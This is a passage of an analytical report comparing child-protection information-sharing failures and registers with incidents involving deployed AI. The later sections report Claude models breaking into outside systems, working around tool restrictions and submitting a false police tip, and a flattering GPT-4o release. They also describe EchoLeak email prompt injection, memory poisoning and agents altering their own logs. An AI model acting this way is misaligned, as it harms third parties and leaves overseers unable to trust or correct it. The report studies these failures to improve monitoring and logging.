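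Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated the same share of families as before. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that they talked more about the family's make-up and about what had changed in light of its history. The gains were concentrated in the more complicated referrals. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved workers from searching for the history, so they could focus on the new allegation. They also estimate that following the score mechanically would have worked less well than letting the workers use it.

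This trial is the best evidence so far that busy people make better decisions when someone puts the old records together for them. Surrey's staff were in a similar position in March 2023, with many files on Sara Sharif's family and 24 hours to decide. But the trial covered only one county, and its main measure was hospital admissions, which capture only some maltreatment. A trial of a similar tool elsewhere, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, was inconclusive about whether children benefited, partly because of the pandemic. For people who sort AI alerts, the first trial is a reason to try showing a short summary of earlier concerns beside each new one, but it is not evidence that this would work.

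Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the best-known tool of this kind since August 2016, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The highest scores lead to a default recommendation to investigate, which supervisors can override. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared decisions before and after the county adopted the tool. Wrong investigations and missed cases both became less common, for Black and for White children. The racial gap in the share of referrals investigated, which had been 11 percentage points, narrowed by 3.3 points.

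There are two reasons for caution about the error rates. First, the researchers counted a decision as right or wrong according to whether the child later went into care, an outcome that the child protection system itself strongly influences. Hospital records, which Grimon and Mills used in their trial, are a more independent check. Second, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, as the list of contributors in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) shows. Screeners do not seem to have followed the tool blindly, though. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that when a technical fault caused some wrong scores to be displayed, screeners were less likely to follow them.

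England has moved more slowly. In April 2024, after recommendations from What Works and others, the Department for Education published guidance for councils that develop or use data analytics. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Guidance for local authorities on data analytics in children's social care* (2024) announced it and stressed the need for proper governance. Two years later the government still had "limited information" about how widely councils used such tools, according to its call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), which asks councils what they are using and what difference it makes.

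## Registers built to link concerns about children: results and objections

Putting old records together helps only if staff know that the records exist. Some governments have therefore built registers that show professionals when someone else is also working with the same child. Dutch law has provided for a national register of this kind since 2010, and researchers have evaluated it several times. England built a much larger one and closed it after little more than a year of use. A court stopped a Scottish scheme for sharing information about every child before it took effect.

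### How the Dutch index works

The *Wet van 4 februari 2010* (2010) created the *verwijsindex risicojongeren*, a reference index for young people at risk that covers people under 23. Professionals such as teachers, social workers and police officers can register a young person if they reasonably suspect that one of the risks named in the law threatens that person's development.

The entry holds the young person's citizen service number, the professional's name and contact details, the date and time, and the date on which the system will delete the entry. It does not include the concern itself. When a second professional registers the same young person, the system matches the entries and alerts both professionals so that they can contact each other. Since 2015 it has also matched entries about different young people in the same family.

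The *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2021), a government letter to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer), explains that the professional must tell the parents or the young person about the entry, the reason for it and where they can object. Professionals don't need consent to make an entry, but they normally need it before they discuss the details with each other.

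This design reveals little if the wrong person sees the index, although even the fact that two agencies are worried about a child is sensitive. The match itself also contains little information. If a school and a youth worker both register a girl because of the same bruise, they get the same alert as if each had noticed something different, and they have to talk to find out which is the case.

### Who used it

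Municipalities must promote the index and make agreements about it with local organisations. Professionals make entries in regional systems, which pass them to the national one. Abraham and Van Dijk counted the entries in the early years (*Evaluatie verwijsindex risicojongeren*, 2015), and Woestenburg, Dörenberg and Veen counted those for 2018 (*Tweede evaluatie Wet verwijsindex risicojongeren*, 2020).

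| Period | Entries | Young people registered | Entries per young person | Areas with few or no entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2010 | 55,477 | 47,522 | 1.2 | – |
| First half of 2014 | 117,720 | 34,009 | 3.5 | 22 of 65 |
| All of 2018 | 250,341 | 56,154 | 4.5 | 21 of 66 |

Between 2010 and 2014 the number of entries in the index doubled, while the number of young people in it fell by more than a quarter. In the first half of 2014, 65% of entries came from organisations that deal with children already in difficulty (youth care offices, school attendance officers, youth welfare institutions and the Child Protection Board), and 5% came from schools. Abraham and Van Dijk found that agencies learned little from many matches because they already knew the family and were past the stage of noticing early signs.

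In the same six months, these matches produced 148,801 alerts about 13,534 young people, an average of 11 each.

Use also varied greatly from place to place. Woestenburg and colleagues report that a third of the 2018 entries came from the Rotterdam region alone. Family doctors hardly took part anywhere, some municipalities had decided to leave schools out of the index, and the police took part only in some regions. A national index should be most useful when a family moves, because the new professionals don't know whom to ask. But a family that moved from Rotterdam to an area where nobody used the index would produce no match there.

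Technical problems prevented some matches from being useful. Some organisations filed young people under their citizen service number and others under a number from the justice system, so staff could not always look up the person an alert was about. Other alerts did not show who had made the matching entry.

### What happened after a match

In the 2015 evaluation, 72% of the professionals who had received a match said it had led to an exchange of information. But when the researchers examined 134 matches, they found that somebody had made contact in only a third of them. The second figure is the better guide to what a typical match achieved, because a professional who had ten matches and followed up only one could still be counted in the 72%.

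When professionals did not contact each other after a match, the most common reason was that they already knew of each other and were working together, so a match without contact was not necessarily a failure. Professionals estimated that about a quarter of matches put them in touch with someone they had not yet spoken to about that young person, which was the index's purpose. About one match in ten led to action to reduce the young person's problems.

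Action on one match in ten may be a good result when following up a match takes an email and perhaps a phone call. Browne and Saqi estimated a lower success rate for screening, and that rate would still have justified an extra home visit. But the ten per cent comes from about 13 matches, and some of the resulting actions might have happened without the index.

*De VIR in beeld* (Abraham and Van Dijk, 2021) re-examined the VIR after its use had grown. There were more than 630,000 matches in 2020, and the researchers estimate from a survey that professionals followed up 60% of the alerts. They estimate that 39% of matches gave professionals more insight, 18% led to earlier coordination, and 21% led professionals to start or change a plan for help. The researchers had little time for the study and could not establish whether any help reached the young people.

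None of these evaluations shows that the index made children safer. The 25 of 65 areas that had recently added nothing to the national database could have served as a comparison, but the areas that used the index may also have been better organised in other ways. In places without the index, professionals relied on local meetings and neighbourhood teams. Abraham and Van Dijk saw indications that the meetings dealt more with problems that had already become serious.

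### Why professionals did not register

In the 2015 survey, 26% of those authorised to use the index named the duty to tell the family as an obstacle. Some did not know how to raise the subject, and others feared losing the family's trust. Another 40% said that in most cases they did not really know when to make an entry.

Five years later Woestenburg and colleagues found much the same. Users saw little point in an entry if earlier ones had produced nothing, or if they already knew who else was involved. Some wrongly believed that they needed consent to make an entry. Others knew the rule but saw no reason to register a child if the parents might refuse to let the professionals talk after a match. The terminology also caused misunderstandings. The Dutch word for an entry, *melding*, made people think of reporting a family for child abuse, and "reference index" suggested referring the child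 to another service. The region of Noord-Holland Noord calls its version "working together early" (Van Dijk, Pluijm and Abraham, 2023, *Evaluatie Verwijsindex Vroeg samenwerken in NHN*).

Some organisations got round the reluctance by automatically registering every young person who entered their own systems. According to the 2015 evaluation, this went against the spirit of the law where nobody could opt a child out, because the law expects a professional to weigh each case. Automatic registration also makes the index less useful, because an entry made for every client does not show which clients are in danger, and a match with such an entry may mean only that the child has two caseworkers.

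The law also didn't make clear enough who should act after a match. It created several coordinating and managing roles, and Woestenburg and colleagues found that in practice these made it hard to tell who was in charge. Two professionals who each learn that the other is worried may both assume that the other will take the lead. The agencies around AR in Southport knew of one another and had met to discuss him, so they could have learned little from an index of this kind.

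An AI company could copy the Dutch design, so that a tester, a support worker and an automated monitor could each register a concern about the same model or user without sharing private conversations from the logs. A company that did this should check from the start which teams never register anything, and how many matches connect people who were not already in contact. The Dutch evaluations suggest that such an index could appear well used while adding little, but they can't show whether it would catch dangerous behaviour by an AI system.

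### The vote to drop the legal duty

In September 2021 Abraham and Van Dijk recommended improving the index, because it partly worked and nothing else did the same job. They wanted the government to reconsider the law if there was no substantial progress within four years. But two months later Westerveld and Peters (2021), in *Motie van de leden Westerveld en Peters*, asked the government to remove the duty from the Youth Act. They argued that many professionals never used the index, that nobody knew whether it led to help, and that it systematically invaded young people's privacy because professionals could register them without consent. The lower house passed their motion in December.

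The motion also asked for legal privacy safeguards in any region that wanted to carry on. The state secretary responsible, Maarten van Ooijen, concluded that he could not do both. He explained why in his answers to an opposing MP, in Van der Plas and Van Ooijen (2024), *Vragen van het lid Van der Plas (BBB) aan de Staatssecretaris*. The duty is tied to the legal basis for storing and sharing the data. That basis is justified partly by the index's ability to find matches across regions and follow families who move. If use became optional, fewer regions would take part, the index would do this less well, and the intrusion would be harder to justify. On this view, poor coverage is also a privacy problem, because families give up some privacy and get little protection in return.

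The regions that use the index well had a reasonable reply. The evaluations found that it achieved more where somebody trained staff and kept organisations involved, and Van der Plas and Van Ooijen do not dispute this. In 2024 the small municipality of Gennep drafted a motion for the congress of the Dutch municipalities' association (VNG). In *Heroverweging en Aanpassing van de Verwijsindex Risicojongeren (VIR)*, Gennep recalled that one purpose of the index was to prevent family tragedies in which professionals did not know of each other's involvement. It said that user groups had drawn up improvement plans, only a minority of municipalities opposed further development, and no effective alternative was in prospect. According to VNG's summary, *Samenvatting en preadvies motie Gennep* (2024), Gennep also wanted to give parents and young people a voice in the system. That November, a member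 of parliament proposed in *Motie van het lid Crijns* (Crijns, 2024) that the lower house ask the government to keep the index in the Youth Act and ensure that every organisation used it in the same way.

Opponents thought the system's supporters were trying to reverse a decision they had lost. Balans' *Open brief aan de Vereniging van Nederlandse Gemeenten (VNG) over de Verwijsindex* (2024) attributes the campaign to Multisignaal, which supplies software for the index, or to its users' association. A supplier has an interest in keeping its product in use, but that does not make Gennep's argument wrong. The argument is weaker in another respect, because success in some regions can't show what the index would achieve nationally. Regions that cooperate well may be the ones that put effort into the index, and the evaluators noted in 2021 that earlier advice on fixing its problems had led to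 little change.

The government has drafted a law to abolish the index. The *Wet vervallen VIR, woonplaatsbeginsel en kwaliteit* would delete the relevant part of the Youth Act from a date set by royal decree. One article of the draft still has to be filled in, and the municipalities' duty continues until a law of this kind takes effect.

### England: ContactPoint and the recording system

England's register, ContactPoint, covered every child, whether or not anyone was worried about them. The Children Act 2004 provided for it after Lord Laming's inquiry into Victoria Climbié's death. It was to hold the name, address, date of birth and identifying number of about 11 million children, with contact details for each child's parents, school, family doctor and any other service involved. It held no case notes. Services dealing with sexual health, mental health or drug use were normally listed only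 with consent, because a teenager who expected a record of the visit might stay away.

The government put the cost of the system at £224 million to build and £41 million a year to run. Practitioners in the first areas began using it in 2009. The coalition government that took office in May 2010 had promised to scrap it, and switched it off that August. Such a short period of partial use can't show whether it would have protected anyone.

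Most of the public argument about ContactPoint was over security. Several hundred thousand people were to have access to it, and in 2007 the tax authority had lost two discs holding the details of 25 million people in families that received child benefit. A register of addresses is dangerous to a mother and child hiding from a violent father, so ContactPoint could conceal some records. This depended on staff knowing which families needed it.

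In 2006 Munro and several researchers in computer security and law raised a different objection. They warned the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, that databases covering so many children could draw attention and money away from the few in serious danger. ContactPoint's defenders could answer that a directory issues no alerts. It would have shown a social worker which school to ring and left the decision to her. That answer works well for the directory, but less well for the assessments and records that the government was introducing alongside it.

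One of these was the Integrated Children's System, a national specification for social care's electronic case records that was meant to produce full and consistent files. Researchers who observed social workers using it, among them Karen Broadhurst, Sue White and David Wastell, found that the workers spent much of their time at a screen, filling in forms that split a family's story into separate boxes. The software also tracked deadlines, and busy teams took shortcuts to meet them. The government loosened the requirements in 2009. Someone trying to understand four years of a child's life may learn less from forty completed forms than from one page that tells the story in order.

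### A single number and a duty to share

England is now trying a narrower approach, without a new central database. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 provides for a single identifier for each child and a duty to share information. The identifier is a number that agencies would attach to their own records, so that a school and a hospital can tell they mean the same child even if one has misspelt the name or the family has moved. The government would prefer to use the NHS number, which it has been testing with local services.

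The duty requires the agencies it covers to share information relevant to a child's safety or welfare, unless they think sharing it would do the child more harm than withholding it. This is close to Sidebotham and colleagues' proposal that sharing become the default.

Under the Act, ministers have to make regulations that choose the identifier and name the bodies that must use it. Those bodies then have to change their systems before every file can carry the number. The Dutch trouble with two kinds of number suggests that a common identifier is worth having, because it removes one obstacle to linking. It does not remove the obstacles that discouraged Dutch professionals.

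In the Southport case, such a duty would have made it much harder for the council's hub to refuse Presfield High School's request for AR's history in 2022. It would not have made Presfield open the safeguarding file it already had.

### Scotland's named person scheme

The Children and Young People (Scotland) Act 2014 would have given every child a "named person", usually a health visitor for young children and a senior teacher later on. The named person would advise the family, help it get services and raise concerns with other agencies. Public bodies would have had to give the named person any information that was likely to be relevant to the child's wellbeing and that they thought the named person ought to have. This threshold was far lower than a test of risk of significant harm. Several charities and parents challenged the law, and the UK Supreme Court ruled in their favour in July 2016.

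The judges objected to the rules on sharing information, not to the idea of a named person, whose aim they called "unquestionably legitimate and benign". They tested the rules against the right to respect for private and family life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. An interference with this right must first be in accordance with the law, which means that people can find and understand the rules and rely on safeguards against arbitrary use. The Scottish rules failed this requirement because professionals had to read the 2014 Act together with data protection law, each of which referred back to the other, and could not easily work out what they were allowed to disclose.

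The interference must also be proportionate. The court asked four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have achieved the aim without unacceptably compromising it?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the effect on the people whose right it limits?

The scheme passed the first two easily, since protecting children's wellbeing is important and a professional with more information is better placed to do it. The difficulty was the balance in individual cases. Bodies could disclose confidential information, including a young person's health details, without asking the family or telling it afterwards. Parents might think they had to accept the named person's advice, and that a refusal would count against them. The court thought that many uses of the scheme could be disproportionate,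 but it did not find that all of them would be.

The Scottish government tried to rewrite the rules, then gave up the compulsory scheme in 2019. Many Scottish children still have a named person because of policy rather than legal duty.

### Safety against privacy

Sidebotham and colleagues think that children's safety should take priority over privacy. Few people disagree when a child is in clear danger, but some do when the concerns are weak. A system that links weak concerns has to collect them before anyone can tell which children are in danger, so most of the families it records will be safe.

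Supporters of linking concerns despite these objections argue that the harms are unequal. A family loses some privacy when its doctor and school talk by phone, but Stephen Meurs died while three people each knew some of the warning signs. Critics reply that a register can also harm children. Parents who expect a record may stop confiding in a health visitor, which deprives the register of information it needs. Staff who receive alerts about hundreds of families may also stop reading them carefully.

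The evidence for the first of these drawbacks is only indirect. The Dutch surveys show that professionals feared damaging trust, but nobody counted the families who stayed away, and Van Ooijen knew of no extensive research on how young people experienced the index. The evidence for the second is stronger. Eleven alerts per young person in six months, many of them repeating what agencies already knew, is a lot to read for little new information. This does not show that anyone missed a real warning because of the volume, but it is a strong reason to prefer a register that records only considered concerns, holds little about each one and deletes entries on a fixed date.

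Whether professionals should have to tell the family is harder to settle. The Supreme Court faulted the Scottish scheme partly because families might never learn that officials had shared their information, but a quarter of the Dutch professionals named the duty to inform as an obstacle to registering. Dropping the duty would probably bring more entries, but it would remove the safeguard that lets a family correct a mistake. Dutch law makes an exception where telling the family would prevent the professional from protecting the child, and in the 2015 survey 8% said they had not told the family because the child's safety or welfare was at risk. Help with telling the family might be more useful to the others than an exemption.

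## Incidents with deployed AI: do the same failures appear?

Governments built registers like the Dutch index assuming that somebody had already noticed something wrong. This is not always true in AI incidents, and three cases from 2025 and 2026 differ in how much anyone knew beforehand. Before a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI staff had read the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT and disagreed about what to do. Some testers had misgivings about the flattering version of GPT-4o before OpenAI released it, but couldn't quite explain them. One of Anthropic's models sent police a false tip about a murder, and the company did not discover it for ten weeks.

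### Tumbler Ridge: a ban and no call to the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot dead two relatives at home and six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated monitors flagged conversations that described gun violence and staff reviewed them. The Wall Street Journal reported after the shooting that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the Canadian police. Managers decided against it. OpenAI says it considered telling the police but did not see a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone, which was its test at the time for alerting them.

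Police officers had gone to the family's home several times over concerns about the shooter's mental health. About two years before the attack, they also took guns from the house and later returned them to the owner. OpenAI could not see the police records and the police did not know about the conversations, so, as in the case of Stephen Meurs, each knew of different warning signs.

OpenAI's staff considered sharing what they knew and applied a rule that looked for signs of a plan in the conversations, but someone who intends violence may never type in a target or a date. There was also a failure of risk ownership, because the ban dealt with the misuse of ChatGPT but not with any danger the person posed to other people, and nobody outside the company knew there was a danger to assess.

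After the police named the shooter, OpenAI found a second account that the shooter had opened after the ban. A new account has no history, much like a family that moved to a new council and was treated as a new case. OpenAI had a record of the ban but did not connect it with the new account until after the deaths.

Later that month OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its test for telling the police, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. It also said that experts in mental health and behaviour now helped with difficult cases. The company promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said it would have reported the June 2025 account under the new rules. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

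In lawsuits against OpenAI that are still open, the victims' families allege that safety staff recommended telling the police and that managers overruled them. OpenAI defended its original decision by saying that the user's account did not meet its threshold. Both claims could be true, in which case the dispute is about whether the threshold and the decision were reasonable.

Some employees wanted to call the police before anything had happened, so the criticism does not rest only on hindsight. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police Alerts*, a digest of press coverage, refers to staff who urged the company to notify police about violent conversations, which its leaders did not always do. But if staff wanted to report many people who never hurt anyone, their concern about this account was a weaker sign than it now appears. OpenAI's statement that it would now report the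 account is weak evidence for the new rules, because it is easy to write a rule that catches a known case. The police might also have done little with a report, since they already knew the family and had given the guns back.

### GPT-4o: a concern that lost to the numbers

OpenAI described how it came to release the flattering GPT-4o update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the release on 25 April 2025, the company ran its usual tests of skills such as mathematics and coding and let a small number of users try the new version, and both sets of results looked good. Some experienced testers who talked with the model reported that it felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but the testers did not name it as the problem, and none of the tests before release measured it.

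The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, started to withdraw it three days later, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

None of the five failures from the inquiries quite fits this case. The testers passed on their concern, and the people responsible considered it but gave more weight to the measured results. The closest match in child protection is the case conference on Stephanie Fox, whose members had the paediatrician's report and discounted it.

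The managers also misread the good results. People tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them, so users would probably have rated the new version well whether or not it was too flattering. Their approval was therefore almost no evidence on that question (a likelihood ratio close to 1), or even suggested that the new version was too flattering, and should not have reassured anyone.

OpenAI has since said it will let testers' impressions block a release even when the measurements look good. Judging whether this rule is sensible requires knowing how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine. If they have doubts about most new versions, the company will soon start to overrule them again.

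### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unwanted actions on real websites during tests and the company's own use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action: running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that should have required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

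Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company attributing most of these events to "persistence," meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip does not fit this description well, because nothing was blocking the model.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved murder, with a form for sending tips to the police. It wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Its instructions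 prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

The tip was less serious than several earlier incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Because of a setup error, the models had access to the real internet while their instructions described a simulation. The two sets of events overlap in time, and together they show how slowly the company learned what its models had done.

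| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system during a test |
| April | The first of three break-ins that Anthropic will disclose in July |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false tip |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review the transcripts (logs) of its tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins |
| August | Anthropic finds the January break-in |
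| 9 September | Anthropic reports on a search of about 481 million transcripts |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the false tip |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The tip took 72 days to discover and another nine to report, or ten by Anthropic's account, which dates the notification to 8 October. A strict deadline for reporting known incidents could have shortened only the nine or ten days between discovery and reporting.

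### Why nobody noticed

Anthropic had records of these events but had not read them. It began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and used an AI agent to decide where to look. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found these in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Both times, Anthropic looked because of something outside the company, and none of its own alarms had gone off.

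Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A program flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the false tip 19 days after it published this result. The two findings don't conflict, since a search for break-ins wouldn't be expected to pick up a false statement on a public form, but they show that even a search of nearly everything finds only what its designers set it to look for.

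The police did not read the tip either. Their website marked it as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Fortune reports that the police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic had told them about it. The spam filter saved detectives from chasing a false lead, but it also meant that the police could not alert Anthropic to the tip.

This is a more extreme form of the inquiries' second failure, in which information sits unread in a file. Someone at The Acorns School had thought AR's history important enough to send to Presfield, whereas nobody at Anthropic had yet formed a concern about the tip. There were some earlier signs of the more serious behaviour. Anthropic had described milder forms of it in the documents it publishes with new models, and in some of the break-ins the model had tried to stop the task. Like a teacher's note about a tired child, a transcript in which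 a model tries to stop usually means little but may be worth a second look.

Almost all of this information comes from Anthropic, whereas the Southport Inquiry could question witnesses and obtain documents. The company withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The members of Congress complained that it had also refused to give them information they had requested. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, welcomed the October disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

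Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring works. It has also built tools that blocked all the October cases in trials. This is encouraging, but the engineers knew those cases when they built the tools. A better test would use incidents they had never seen.

### Where AI oversight differs from child protection

An AI log can contain nearly everything the system received and produced, whereas a social worker's file contains what somebody thought worth writing down. Investigators can therefore search the log for signs that nobody noticed or understood at the time. AR's agencies could not do this for the months when he stayed in his room and refused appointments.

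Even a full log records only what happened on the company's own system. Anthropic's transcript could show that the model had submitted a form, but not that the police website had treated it as spam. OpenAI's logs contained violent conversations but no record of the guns in the house. To learn such things, a company has to ask someone outside it, just as Surrey's staff needed to ring the police about Sara Sharif's father.

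There is also far more material to review in AI oversight. English children's social care receives about 650,000 referrals a year, while Anthropic's wider search covered more than 700 times as many transcripts. Reading the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at a minute each would take one person about 90 years of full-time work, so programs have to do most of the reading. Even if the second program wrongly raised the alarm on only one in a thousand of them, people would be left with 9,200 false alarms.

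Companies don't always have such programs running where they need them. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its AI agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. That same month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

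One model runs as many copies, so a fault seen in one conversation probably exists in all of them. A model that did something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks and carried out a million tasks a day would do it about ten times a day, for different customers, each of whom might think it a one-off. Evidence builds up faster than it would from any family, so the developer can miss the same warning thousands of times but can also count how often the behaviour occurs. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

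Developers can also use replay to test an explanation. The models may have carried out the break-ins because they believed they were in a simulation, as their instructions said. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real and ran Claude Mythos 5 on it again. The model still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This suggests that the misunderstanding alone does not explain the behaviour.

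But developers can replay only the model, not the June 2025 discussion at OpenAI or the life of the user it was about. In Tumbler Ridge and the GPT-4o release, people made the decisions that mattered, and investigators have to study those decisions as they would a social worker's, with the same risk of hindsight bias.

### Which of the five failures carry over

| Failure in the inquiries | Closest AI case | Does it carry over? |
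|---|---|---|
| Information never shared | OpenAI did not tell the police about the banned account | Yes, where the concern has to leave the company |
| Information shared but not read | Anthropic had the transcripts; the police website had the tip | Yes, on a much larger scale |
| Information distorted in passing | None of the three clearly shows it | Possible, but not shown here |
| Information that faded over time | OpenAI did not connect the second account with the ban | Partly |
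| Information owned by nobody | The ban left any danger to other people unassessed | Yes for users, less so for models |

Unread records are the closest match between the child-death inquiries and incidents with deployed AI, but AI companies need a different remedy. Child protection agencies had to persuade busy people to open a file that someone had already marked as important, whereas AI companies first have to find the important records among hundreds of millions and then get a person to look at them. Asking staff at Anthropic to write down more would do little to solve either problem.

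Logs should make distortion rarer, because whoever receives a concern can check the original words. The social worker who looked for Darryn Clarke had only the message. Logs help less if people see only a program's summary of each transcript, since the summary can omit the detail that would have made the case urgent. Fading also works differently with logs. A log does not become less alarming with age, as AR's risk ratings did, but a change of account or model version can separate it from the case where it is needed.

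Responsibility for a model is usually clearer than responsibility for AR was. Nobody doubted that Anthropic had to deal with Claude's behaviour, and the company could turn off internet access without anyone else's consent. Dangerous users are harder to deal with because the company may be the only one to have seen the warning, but it can't visit the person's home, and the police can't act on a conversation they don't know about.

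In the GPT-4o case, the right people heard a concern but gave it too little weight, a failure that is not among the five. The child-death inquiries found it too. Munro found that as agencies got better at sharing information, the inquiry reports kept criticising how staff assessed it. A company that fixes its reporting channels can expect the same criticism of how its staff assess the concerns they receive.

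These cases show that such failures can happen at AI companies, but not how common they are. People know about Tumbler Ridge because eight people died, and about the GPT-4o update because users noticed the flattery. Anthropic's search is a partial exception. It covered millions of transcripts in which nothing had gone wrong, but it began only after a scandal at a competitor. OpenAI could similarly use its own records to count the other accounts it banned for violent conversations in the months around June 2025, note which ones its staff had wanted to report, and find out as far as possible how many of their owners went on to hurt someone.

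## What AI logs should hold, how long to keep them, and the cost to privacy

OpenAI can count the other accounts it banned only if it still has records showing what its staff decided and why. An AI company has to choose what to record before it knows which conversations will matter. It also has to decide when to delete the conversations, nearly all of which are private ones with people who will never hurt anyone.

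### What an investigator needs to see

Ezell and colleagues started from the possible causes of an incident and asked which records would reveal each one. The cause may be how the developer built the system, the circumstances of its use, or how the agent carried out the task, for instance if it overlooked a warning.

They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could email a Copilot user hidden instructions that led the model to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices did not explain why the model complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised that the text came from someone else and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the prompts that followed it, the model's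 reasoning and output, and a history of changes to Copilot's defences.

Some attacks take much longer. Suppose an email in March tricks an office agent into saving a note that copies of invoices should go to an outside address. In June another agent reads the note and sends the invoices. The June log shows only that the agent followed a saved note, so explaining the leak also requires the March log. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what to record about attacks on agents. It puts more weight than Ezell and colleagues do on what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, who delegated a task to whom, and the messages agents send each other.

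Together the two papers ask for roughly the following.

| What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The user's messages, the system prompt, and any web pages, emails or files the model received | What was the task, and did something in the input mislead the model? |
| The model's reasoning, answers and actions | What did it do, and did it write down a plan first? |
| Each tool call, with the tool's version, response and errors | Did the tool fail, or did the agent choose or use it wrongly? |
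| The tools the agent could have used | Did it have more access than the task needed? |
| Everything it read from or wrote to memory | Did the instruction come from an earlier session? |
| The chain of delegation | Which person or agent started the task? |
| The identity and permissions behind each action | Was the agent using its own access or a user's? |
| Messages between agents | Did one agent go wrong, or did the fault arise between them? |
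| The freedom the agent had by design, and how much it had in practice | Could a person have stopped it, and did anyone approve the step? |
| The output of filters and other safeguards | Did a safeguard miss the problem? |
| The exact model version and settings, such as how random its answers are | Does this belong with other incidents, and can someone rerun it? |
| A change log for each version | Did a recent update cause the problem? |
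| Times, session and a coded user identifier | In what order did things happen, and which events belong together? |

These lists are proposals. Ezell and colleagues applied theirs to EchoLeak using only public information. Pustozerova and colleagues call theirs preliminary and leave open how long before and after an incident the log needs to run. Recording everything also takes a lot of storage.

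Some items reveal much more about people than others. Version numbers, settings, change logs and lists of permitted tools contain almost nothing personal, so a developer could keep them for years with little effect on anyone's privacy. Most of the private information about users is in the messages, the files and the agent's memory.

An investigator must also be able to trust the log. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent under an attacker's control may alter its own logs, and that an attacker who knows what the company records can design an attack that leaves no trace. They therefore want storage that an agent can't tamper with. Even without an attack, the clocks on different agents' machines may disagree, so a chronology built from their timestamps can put an answer before its question.

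### How to write down a concern

Even a perfect log is too long for most people to read, so when a tester or a monitor thinks something is wrong, somebody has to write a short note about it. The child-death cases suggest what that note should contain.

An AI log should keep what happened separate from what someone thought it meant. Stephen Meurs's social workers believed that the health visitor had seen him when she had only seen his siblings. A note reading "Called at the home, saw the other children, did not see Stephen" would have been hard to misread. In the case of the false murder tip, the observation is that Claude referred to a description that the page did not contain. Anthropic's view that the model was only producing example content is an interpretation. It may well be right, but it belongs in a separate field with a name and a date, so that a later reader who doubts it still has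 the facts.

The line between the two is not always clear. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a browser log may show only that somebody clicked a certain part of a web page, which means little to a reader. "Clicked the approve button" is much more useful, but a person or program has to work that out from the page and may get it wrong, so it is safest to store both.

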